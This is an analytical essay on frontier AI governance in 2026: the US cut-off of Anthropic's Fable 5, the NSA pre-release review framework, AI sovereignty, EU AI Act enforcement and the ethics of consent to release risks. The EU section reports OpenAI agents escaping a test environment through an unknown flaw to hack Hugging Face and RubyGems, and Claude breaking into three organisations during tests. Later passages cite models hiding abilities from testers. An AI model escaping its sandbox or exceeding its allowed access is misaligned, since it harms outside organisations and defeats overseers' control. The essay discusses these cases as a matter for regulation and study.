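Some of the order's critics accept part of this argument. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that the action may have been legitimate. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

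These are good arguments for restricting a dangerous model, but not for restricting it by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, the order would have left Fable 5 available to every American, including criminals who could have used the same bypass. It would still have cut off a Dutch hospital's security team, which was hardly a threat. AI Frontiers suggests that the government may have wanted to block the model for everyone and used export controls because they were convenient. That seems plausible, since Congress had passed no law for recalling an AI model.

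The government could control access to these two models almost completely because they ran on Anthropic's computers, but it had much less control over the danger. The cybersecurity experts wrote that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, were only months behind the best American ones. Chatham House says that stopping a model just before release does not slow the development of the next one. It also warns that shutting out allies and foreign safety institutes leaves everyone with less evidence about the risks.

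### The voluntary framework

Ten days before the cut-off, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order told agencies to design a voluntary scheme for reviewing models before release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government helps choose.

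The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence. Just Security points out that a mandatory scheme would have needed a basis in existing law or a new law from Congress.

Many people doubt that the scheme is voluntary in practice. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The broad launch had to wait until the administration approved it in July. The Center for American Progress argues that the request was hard to refuse because OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic.

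On the day of OpenAI's limited release, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto involuntary" licensing regime. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, described it as an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS.

"Licensing" fairly describes what happened that summer, since OpenAI waited for the government's agreement before a full release. But an ordinary licensing law would tell companies what they had to prove and let them appeal. The administration finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable but wants public thresholds. She notes that for encryption software, the government published the key lengths that triggered controls and kept only its assessment methods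 classified.

According to leaks reported in The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), the framework covers closed models and exempts open-source ones. If so, it leaves out the models that are hardest to control after release, because nobody can recall them.

The framework may also affect what other governments can learn. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing their models with those governments. Countries at the G7 discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to advanced models. The scheme would help the countries it included, but Chatham House expects it to increase fears of a widening gap between them and the rest.

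The Atlantic Council proposes requiring the government to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before it suspends a widely used model. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. These limits would make a hasty order less likely, but foreign governments would still have no right to see the evidence or respond to it.

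### Reactions in allied countries

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be wrong to accept the situation without building more of its own technology and finding other suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Canada had published a national AI strategy the week before, promising to strengthen its sovereignty and work with like-minded countries.

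French politicians were more alarmed. Gabriel Attal, a presidential candidate, compared the cut-off to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Another candidate, Bruno Retailleau, warned that a country dependent on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight". President Emmanuel Macron promoted a joint AI effort with India. France also cited the Anthropic case when it announced that it would replace the American data company Palantir with a French supplier. This was a change of policy, but Palantir does not supply France with a frontier model, so replacing it does not solve the problem the order exposed.

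Two Dutch politicians called for action, though neither announced any. Geert Wilders joined the calls for AI sovereignty. Bart Groothuis, a member of the European Parliament, said that Europe needed its own language models and open-weight models or would face "digital colonization".

Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting. The model had been released only three days earlier, so the hospitals can't have depended on it much. Around the same time, a group of companies including the defence firm BAE Systems announced that they would design Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model".

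The British government had begun a different approach before the order. In April its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that Britain would work with France, Germany, Canada and other "middle powers" on AI security, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Other governments were interested because Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos and shown that it could exploit security weaknesses. The European Commission had also proposed measures on chips, cloud computing and AI shortly before the cut-off. The order made such plans more urgent.

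### What AI sovereignty can secure

AI sovereignty is a country's ability to obtain, run and govern AI without another country's permission. Kerry (2026) reports in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* that by 2026 some 46 countries were putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects. A country may want quite different things from these projects, whether access that nobody can cut off, its own rules for how people use AI at home, or influence over dangers that companies create abroad.

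| | Assured access | Rules at home | Influence over risks abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| National model | Yes, but probably to a weaker model | Yes, including rules on training | Little |
| Domestic data centre | To computing power, but not to foreign models | Yes, for the data centre itself | Some bargaining power |
| Downloaded open-weight model | Yes, to that version | Yes, for its use | Almost none |

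A national model would have protected its users from the June order, but a competitive one is extremely expensive. AI Frontiers noted in June that Meta planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and that Meta's models still trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Many countries have more modest programmes. Singapore's, for example, builds on Qwen, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Singapore can keep using the version it has, but it would depend on Alibaba or another developer for a better one.

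Running a foreign model in a domestic data centre does not guarantee access to it. The June order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, so a French company would have lost Fable 5 even if the model ran on a server in Paris. A country with its own model and data centres would still probably need imported chips. Kerry argues that no country, including the United States and China, can develop AI entirely alone, and that countries should manage their dependence on each other.

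AI Frontiers describes data centres as a source of bargaining power. Anthropic is so short of computing power that it agreed to pay a competitor, xAI, $1.25 billion a month for more. If American companies needed European data centres and customers, cutting Europe off would cost them more, and Washington might hesitate. This could help, but it would not guarantee access, since the government overruled Anthropic in June even though the company already had strong commercial reasons to keep serving its foreign customers.

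A country can regulate AI at home without having its own model. It can decide which AI systems its hospitals may use, and the European Union's AI Office has legal powers to evaluate foreign models. But a domestic alternative makes such rules easier to enforce, because a government may be reluctant to confront a foreign supplier that its hospitals cannot replace.

National models offer the least protection against dangers from abroad. A French model might help a French hospital find and fix flaws in its software, but it would not stop someone from attacking the hospital with an American or Chinese model. Having its own model would also give France no more say in how an American company tested its next release.

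Countries can gain more influence by supplying things that foreign developers need. The supply chain for advanced chips runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and Britain has much of the world's expertise in testing AI. Although Britain had no say in the order, its AI Security Institute had contributed to Fable 5's safety by helping to test the model's safeguards before release. AI Frontiers argues that middle powers should combine these advantages, share ways of testing models and monitoring incidents, and bargain together.

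### Whether more national programmes would reduce global risk

If more countries could build advanced AI, no single government could cut everyone else off from it, and power would be less concentrated in a few companies. More countries would also have engineers who understood the technology well enough to help regulate it or defend against it. These advantages matter most to people who fear that whoever controls the strongest systems could dominate everyone else.

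But every new frontier developer is another place where something could go wrong. If each developer independently had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, five developers would bring a total risk of about 4.9% a year, and ten about 9.6%. The real figures are unknown. A careful newcomer might be safer than the existing companies, but competition could make all of them less careful. An agreement to slow down would also be harder to reach, because more governments would have to accept limits on programmes they had just paid for.

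The effect depends largely on what countries build. Most national projects pose little risk of this kind if they adapt existing models to local languages, but they also do little to reduce the power of the leading companies. Britain's planned frontier model could pose more risk and also do more to reduce that power. AI Frontiers suggests that governments could pool their money, as several European countries did to build the Eurofighter Typhoon combat aircraft. A shared programme would add one new competitor instead of several, though its members would depend on each other's permission.

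To reduce global risk, testing and defence look like a better use of public money than a race to match the American companies. A country that can find dangerous abilities in foreign models, and fix flaws in its own software before attackers exploit them, is safer whoever builds the next model. But testing and defence would not have restored anyone's access to Fable 5 in June, so governments that mainly want assured access will still have a reason to build their own models, even if this adds to everyone else's risk.

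## The European Union's rules for models built elsewhere

European governments could not stop the United States from cutting off Fable 5, but they have some power over the companies that build such models. The European Union's AI Act sets conditions for selling AI in a market of about 450 million people, wherever the developer is based. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the Union's executive, has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission's first important cases will probably concern OpenAI and Anthropic.

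### How the Act reaches California and Hangzhou

The Act binds any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*. Placing a model on the market means supplying it there for the first time as part of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge, under the definitions in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*. The Act therefore covers a Californian company that lets customers in Paris use its model over the internet, and a Hangzhou company, such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, that offers Europeans its model's weights as a free download.

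The foreign company must then appoint a representative in the EU, according to The Next Web. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists the main duties for every general-purpose model. The company must write technical documentation and explain what the model can and cannot do to businesses that build it into their products. It must also have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the model's training data.

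Extra duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those whose advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives examples including biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and hacking.

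Publishing a model's weights does not exempt a developer from the extra duties. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral have signed it.

### What the Commission can do

The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office, which usually begins by asking a company for information. *Article 91* of the AI Act requires a formal request to state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. The office can then evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. If the evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can tell the company to reduce it. *Article 93* also allows the Commission to request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

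The Commission can fine a company that ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 3% of 2025 revenue would be slightly less than €400 million, according to ZDFheute's *Sorge vor Künstlicher Intelligenz*. That is hundreds of times California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation.

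The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. It sent questions about security to about 10 developers of the most advanced models and questions about copyright and training data to about 20 companies, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Some of the companies were Chinese.

These powers only allow the Commission to fine a company or close the European market to it, not to shut down a computer in San Francisco. ZDFheute reported that officials were not discussing bans and that proceedings usually take months or even years.

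### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped their test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's internal software, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In July 2026, days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic revealed that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. Claude was supposed to attack a simulation, but Anthropic's testing partner had left it connected to the real internet.

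Both companies told the Commission about these incidents before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They also handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, that the AI Office had found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The office asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European organisations, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments since. The replies arrived on 24 November.

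On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI that month, though the decision might be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It had announced no proceedings by 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

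According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), OpenAI's models left a test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report that the Act required after the incident. California's narrower reporting rule might not have covered such an incident.

### Whether the Act covers testing before release

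The companies' best defence is probably the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that companies use only for research or prototyping before release. Both hacks happened during tests, so some lawyers think the Act does not cover them.

The Commission replies that the duty to reduce systemic risks applies from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Article 55 of the Act gives this position some support, because it requires developers to deal with risks from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. A duty to prevent loss of control would also be much less useful if it began only at release. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal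 research.

The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial outside a laboratory or simulation, meant to gather data. Hugging Face is a real company, but nobody at OpenAI planned a trial on it. Anthropic's tests are closer to the definition because Claude had real internet access, although it was given that access by mistake.

The exemption ends when a model goes on the market, so it would not protect a company that was testing a model it already sold in Europe.

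Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models. He describes the Act as product legislation, centered on when a company puts something on the market. The Commission's interpretation fits the Act's purpose better, but the exemption is broad enough that a court could side with the companies.

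The dispute shows a weakness in any power that depends on market access. A regulator can protect children from an unsafe toy by keeping it out of the shops, but an AI model that escapes during testing could attack a hospital in Lyon before its developer has sold anything in Europe. Withdrawing the model afterwards may achieve little. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin points out that a company can say it has shut the model down and is using a different one.

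The threat of fines and lost sales can still make a company more careful in its laboratory if it wants European customers, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. A company that builds a powerful model only for its own use, or for a government outside Europe, has much less to lose. California is better placed to regulate internal use because SB 53 expressly covers its risks and the companies' headquarters are within the state's jurisdiction.

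Pandit suggests checking whether OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their promises under the code of practice, which include reassessing risks after serious incidents. He also thinks regulators could restrict a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the safety problems. That would address the danger more directly than a sales ban, though the Commission would need to know about the model in time.

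### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way companies adopt EU rules worldwide. It happens when the European market is too valuable to abandon and making a separate European version of a product would cost more than following the EU's rules everywhere. Governments elsewhere may then copy the rules, partly because their own companies already follow them.

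Frontier models seem well suited to this, since a test of whether a model can help someone make a virus has the same result in Brussels and Nairobi. American companies have signed the code of practice, and two briefed the Commission in July, before it could fine them. This suggests that European rules affect how companies behave at home.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, because major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and California now requires large developers to publish them. If OpenAI tests its next model thoroughly, it will be hard to tell whether the EU's rules, California's law or the company's own caution was responsible.

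Companies can also treat Europe as a separate market. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its image-and-text Llama models in the EU, and in 2025 the licence for Llama 4 excluded companies and individuals based there. Europeans could still use products that others had built with the models. Apple delayed its main AI features for iPhone users in the EU until 2025. These cases show that withholding AI from Europe is practical, but they are poor evidence of how companies respond to the AI Act, because Meta was mainly worried about privacy law and Apple blamed a competition law. Meta did, however, refuse to sign the AI Act's code of practice.

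Other governments have not copied the Act consistently. South Korea has passed a broad AI law with some similar features. Colorado's 2024 law took a similar approach to risky uses of AI, but the state replaced it two years later.

American pressure may weaken the effect further. After the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under its competition rules for digital markets, President Trump threatened it with "substantial" tariffs, according to The Next Web. An EU official told the news agency AFP that dependence on the United States influences how the EU enforces its AI rules. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, waited months for access to test the leading models, partly because of the American export order, and an official conceded that this could happen again.

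The Brussels effect is therefore probably strongest for documentation and safety tests, which cost little to extend worldwide once a company has done them for Europe. A rule that made models much less useful or much slower to release would give companies a stronger reason to withhold them from Europe. Europeans would then lose access to the models but remain exposed to anyone who used them against Europe from abroad.

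### Rules for people who did not vote for them

About one person in 18 lives in the EU. People elsewhere generally cannot vote for the European Parliament, but some of its decisions affect the models they use.

The companies have only a modest complaint. They chose to sell in Europe, they could comment while experts drafted the code of practice, and they can challenge a fine in court. They can also stop selling there if they find the conditions intolerable. Stilz's theory would allow the EU to set such conditions, since they do not seriously harm outsiders.

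Users outside Europe have a better objection to these rules than developers do. Someone in Kenya did not choose to sell anything in Europe and has no right to a hearing in Brussels. If a developer changes its model everywhere to satisfy the Commission, a European judgment about what counts as harmful manipulation could affect the answers Kenyans get. But the same user probably gains from European rules that protect against cyberattacks or engineered viruses, and loses very little.

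But the Act does not treat Kenyans' safety as equal to Europeans'. The Commission can order a company to reduce a systemic risk only if the risk exists "at Union level", and the definition of systemic risk refers to effects on the EU market. A model that could help make a pandemic virus would endanger both Kenya and Europe. However, the Commission might have no grounds to act against a model that was dangerous only in Swahili, or only to the kind of power grid that Kenya uses. California's definition of catastrophic risk has no such limit.

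The Act gives Europeans some influence over systems built abroad, which is more than they had when Washington cut off Fable 5. They elect the Parliament that helped write the Act, and the Commission can demand answers from a Californian company on their behalf. This is still much less than a veto, because the Commission cannot stop a training run in another country and may hesitate to use the powers it has for fear of tariffs or of losing access to American models.

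Europeans who suffer damage may also struggle to get compensation. Pandit warns that when an AI agent hacks someone, it is not always clear whether the developer or the user is liable. ZDFheute reports that four members of the European Parliament from different parties have asked the Commission for an AI liability law so that victims do not go "empty-handed".

### What member states gave up and what they kept

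The AI Act also moved power within Europe. It is a single-market law, and passing one takes a majority of the Parliament and a qualified majority of the Council, where national governments vote. A qualified majority is usually 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A country can therefore lose the vote and still have to follow the law. The Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 and the Council in May, according to European Sources Online.

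The AI Act generally forbids member states to restrict AI in ways it does not authorise, so they gave up most of their freedom to set stricter rules. Americans would call this "ceiling preemption". Member states also gave the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so a French or Irish regulator cannot open its own AI Act case against OpenAI.

Subsidiarity supports European action here, because a small country would struggle to test a frontier model or to influence a company by threatening to shut it out of the national market. But a government that thinks the Commission is too timid with Washington has few ways to act alone.

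Member states kept control of national security, and the Act does not cover AI systems used only for military or national security purposes. Member states can also pass laws that protect workers more than the Act does when employers use AI. National authorities still supervise most businesses that use AI, and privacy regulators keep their separate powers under privacy law. Italy's regulator used those powers to block ChatGPT for about a month in 2023 and to act against DeepSeek in 2025.

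The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act. The Commission proposed the law, and national parliaments received the draft. The Committee of the Regions, which represents local and regional governments, gave an opinion on 7 May but had no vote. The Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, and the Council approved the law on 29 June. It took effect in late July, days before the first of the rules it postponed were due to apply.

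Those rules cover "high-risk" AI. The Omnibus delayed the rules for sensitive uses, including some by police forces and personnel departments, from August 2026 to December 2027. It delayed the rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. Its preamble attributes the delays to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

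The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for frontier models, and it gave the AI Office more power. The office already supervised AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model, and it now also supervises systems whose developer belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. National authorities cannot force the office to act against a system it supervises, but they can ask it to, and it must tell them within four months whether it will and explain any refusal.

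## Company decisions to release frontier models, and the consent of those at risk

The company that builds a frontier model normally decides whether to release it, though governments can attach conditions. Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025) asked in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* whether the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, could rightly make the release decision on behalf of everyone else. Häggström concluded that companies act wrongly when they keep building more powerful systems without any meaningful guarantee that these will not kill everyone.

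### The taxi and the Trinity test

Häggström imagines a passenger in a taxi with two close relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström argues that Altman's decision about GPT-5 is similar because the possible harm is again vastly greater than the benefit. GPT-5 would be a very useful product for many millions of customers, but it might also seize control from humans and perhaps kill everyone.

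He lists three differences between the cases and thinks they all strengthen the argument for restraint. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new AI model. About eight billion lives are at stake instead of four. And the taxi driver asks permission, whereas Altman had asked few people or none.

The lack of permission is the most damaging of these differences, because even people who chose not to use GPT-5 were exposed to the risk. The other two are less clear-cut, since an unknown probability could be far below 1%, and a model that helps millions of people offers much more than five minutes saved.

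Häggström compares the release of frontier models to the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion. Some physicists in the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, had worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Most thought this very unlikely. Three of them studied the question more closely and agreed, but their report called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Häggström sees an eerie similarity in the technical report on GPT-4, an earlier model. In it, OpenAI judged that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own. OpenAI also said that more research was needed, but the release went ahead, as the Trinity test had.

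The physicists' report is dated 1946, after the first nuclear test, so the Manhattan Project did not ignore its call for more work. But if the physicists still wanted more work a year after the test, the people in charge could not have been certain beforehand. We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but that does not show the decision was reasonable at the time, just as jumping a bridge in a car is not reasonable merely because the driver will usually land safely.

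The physicists could at least calculate how a nuclear reaction spreads, but AI developers depend mainly on testing. Häggström gives three reasons to distrust it: no set of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter, a capable model may hide its abilities from the testers, and the testers have to run the model before they know whether it is safe. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during tests show that running a model to test it can itself be dangerous. A company that asks for consent only at release may therefore have already exposed people to the risk.

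### How much risk is acceptable

If GPT-5 had a one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He takes this figure seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about how to handle tiny probabilities of enormous harm. Including 10¹⁶ possible future people would raise the expected deaths to ten billion, but Häggström considers this an impractical detour when people alive today are themselves in danger.

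The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept in return for continued AI development. His own is 2%, because he hopes AI will save humanity from other threats. Häggström doesn't give his own number, but he thinks the current risk is well into double digits and far above what he would accept. He also thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small.

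He also warns against applying a figure like 2% to each release separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%, so extinction would be more likely than survival. Releases by all companies count towards this total. For the combined risk of 35 releases to stay at 2%, each could carry a risk of only about one in 1,700.

Real releases don't carry equal risks. Many are small improvements on models that have done no great harm, and most of the danger probably comes from a few much more capable models. The calculation still shows why a company cannot judge its own release in isolation. Aaronson's figure raises a further problem, because the 2% risk of extinction he would accept also falls on people who would accept none.

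### What developers' own staff say

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Two current Anthropic employees publicly supported him, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive work. Samuel Marks, who leads another team there, said that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

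In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in September that he favoured voluntary steps to slow down as well as binding rules. According to Häggström, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 25% in 2023.

Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that sceptics see such warnings as a way to make AI products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that his post was a marketing stunt. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. This makes a marketing motive implausible in his case but does not show that his forecast is right.

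Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, and people who choose to work on AI safety probably worry more than most. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. Surveys may also be a poor guide. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) question whether an earlier survey could show that AI threatens human survival at all, and they find that the usual account of how it would is far from complete.

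Even if the numbers are wrong, the statements matter morally, because a company whose senior staff believe they may be helping to kill everyone cannot plead ignorance. Coxon said that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt they had to win the race because no rival would be as responsible. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he thought the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure but did not dismiss it as fake. That same week, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

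### From self-government to a say over AI

The case for giving outsiders a say over frontier AI can start from the right to self-government:

1. People have a right to a say in the direction of their own community.
2. AI built elsewhere can change that community or end it.
3. They therefore have a claim to a say over that AI.

Most people would accept the first step, but the right it describes is too narrow to support the argument. A community's right to make its own decisions does not automatically cover every outside decision that affects it. Augusta Township's voters could decide how to use the township's land, but they would have had no right to stop a neighbouring county from opening a shopping centre, even if it ruined the township's shops and changed life there more than any rezoning.

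One way to fill the gap is to give the people affected a say. *The Right to AI* (2025) argues that decisions affecting the public should include input from those they affect, citing AI systems that influence loans and university admissions. The argument works well where, as in these cases, an identifiable person can ask for an explanation and redress. As a general rule, it is the all-affected principle again, and Nozick's suitors and Harvard's rejected applicants are still a problem for it.

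The second step claims that AI built elsewhere can change a community and that it could end one. The first claim is plainly true, but the second is less certain and depends partly on judgements like Hubinger's. The argument doesn't require certainty, because people can object to a serious risk before anyone knows whether the harm will happen.

The danger of destruction supports the conclusion much better than the prospect of change does. If a chatbot takes work from a town's translators, its developer is in much the same position as any business with a cheaper product. The translators may deserve help from their government, but they have no obvious right to vote on the chatbot's release. An AI system that might kill the townspeople is different, because a community that no longer exists cannot govern itself. The right in the first step is therefore worth little without protection from destruction.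 This fits Stilz's rule that a people may affect outsiders but may not seriously endanger them.

People can have a claim to be protected from a risk without having a claim to help decide how much of it is acceptable. If everyone agreed on what counted as safe enough, an expert regulator could enforce that standard without consulting anybody. But people disagree about how much risk is worth taking, and technical expertise cannot settle that disagreement. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticizes AI technologists for setting these tolerances themselves, in place of democratic deliberation. The extension argument therefore gives people at risk a good claim to help set the limits on dangerous AI, but not a say over AI in general.

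An argument from coercion would protect fewer people. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) examines whether developers coerce users through the rules they build into a model. Supporters of the coercion argument would have to show that such coercion is possible and unjustified, that democratic methods could justify it, and that giving the decision to experts could not prevent the wrong. Even if they succeeded, the argument would only protect a model's users from its rules, so someone who never used the model but died because of it would have no claim.

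### Valentini's two elections

A large stake in a decision does not by itself give a person a strong claim to a vote on it. Valentini writes in *Who Should Decide?* that she minded having no vote on Brexit more than having none in the 2016 American presidential election, although she thinks the American result mattered more to her. As an Italian living in Britain, she could escape Brexit by moving back to the continent, and eventually did, but she doubted anyone could escape the Trump presidency.

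She gives two reasons. Britain could easily have let long-term EU residents vote, whereas a worldwide vote for the American president would be unworkable. She had also moved to Britain expecting to keep her rights as an EU citizen, and the referendum threatened to change them without her agreement. She concedes that people could dispute the second reason, since every EU country has always had the right to leave.

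By this reasoning, a farmer in Bolivia has a weak claim to vote on the release of GPT-5. A worldwide vote on each new model would be as unworkable as a worldwide vote for the American president, and OpenAI had made no agreement with the farmer that the release could break. But this excuses OpenAI only from holding a vote. The company could still have delayed the release or reduced the risk without one.

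Her comparison relies on her own feelings about two elections, which she offers as provisional evidence. A danger of extinction might produce stronger feelings than either election did, but those feelings would still be hard to turn into a right to vote if nobody could organise an election on the question.

### Hansson's dilemma

Doctors ask patients for consent before giving them risky treatments. Häggström considers whether AI companies could do the same, and draws on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that extending informed consent to large projects creates a dilemma. If everyone at risk has a veto, almost no large project can go ahead. OpenAI, for example, would face 8,000 vetoes if even one in a million people worldwide refused to accept GPT-5. If not everyone has a veto, some people must bear the risk without being able to opt out, which Hansson would not call informed consent.

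The problem long predates AI. In his article on risk for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson points out that requiring actual consent from everyone put at risk would let any resident of a town stop everyone else there from driving. The result would be "a society of stalemates".

*Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article that draws on Hansson's work, describes two principles that both seem attractive. The individualist principle allows exposing a person to a risk only if that person gains more than she risks. The collectivist principle also counts gains to other people. Suppose faster AI development carried a 2% risk of extinction but was likely to produce a cure for a fatal disease. A patient with the disease might gladly accept the risk, while a healthy child would probably lose by it. The individualist principle would therefore forbid faster development. The collectivist principle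 might allow it if enough patients benefited, but the same reasoning could justify sacrificing some people for others.

Hansson's proposal lies between the two. Each person has a right not to have others impose risks on her, but this right is overridden when the risk is part of a fair system that works to her advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but each also gets to drive.

Frontier AI does not clearly pass this test. The Bolivian farmer may benefit from a chatbot or a new medicine, but she has no comparable power to endanger OpenAI's executives, and much of the profit goes abroad. Sharing the benefits more widely would make the arrangement fairer, but it would not help her if AI caused human extinction, because nobody would be left to compensate her.

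### Whose democratic consent

Häggström accepts that individual consent is impractical and asks for democratic consent instead. He argues that companies need it even if their plans succeed, because advanced AI would disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society. Obtaining it would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaigns and voters were well informed about it. He wrote in August 2025 that neither condition was met.

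He does not say which electorate he means. He wants strict regulation first in the United States, where the leading companies are, and then binding international agreements. American voters are the only ones who can control those companies through their own government. AI was an issue in their 2026 midterm elections, but much of the debate concerned data centres. Even if American voters were perfectly informed, they could not consent on behalf of Bolivians.

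*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that the changes from advanced AI may be "so profound as to require democratic consent". It compares Western projects run by large technology companies, by national governments or by a US-led alliance. Voters in the allied countries could approve a joint project, which would give it wider consent than one country's project, but most of the people at risk live elsewhere.

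*Crossed Wires*, a column in the South African newspaper Daily Maverick, calls for a referendum on technologies that affect all of humanity. A worldwide referendum would in principle include everyone, but no institution could run it, and many governments would not allow a free vote. A narrow majority could also accept a risk of death on behalf of billions of people who voted against it.

Asking each country separately would respect national self-government, but requiring all of them to agree would bring back the veto. Suppose a project is safe and beneficial, and each of the UN's 193 members has a 2% chance of wrongly refusing it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is about 98%.

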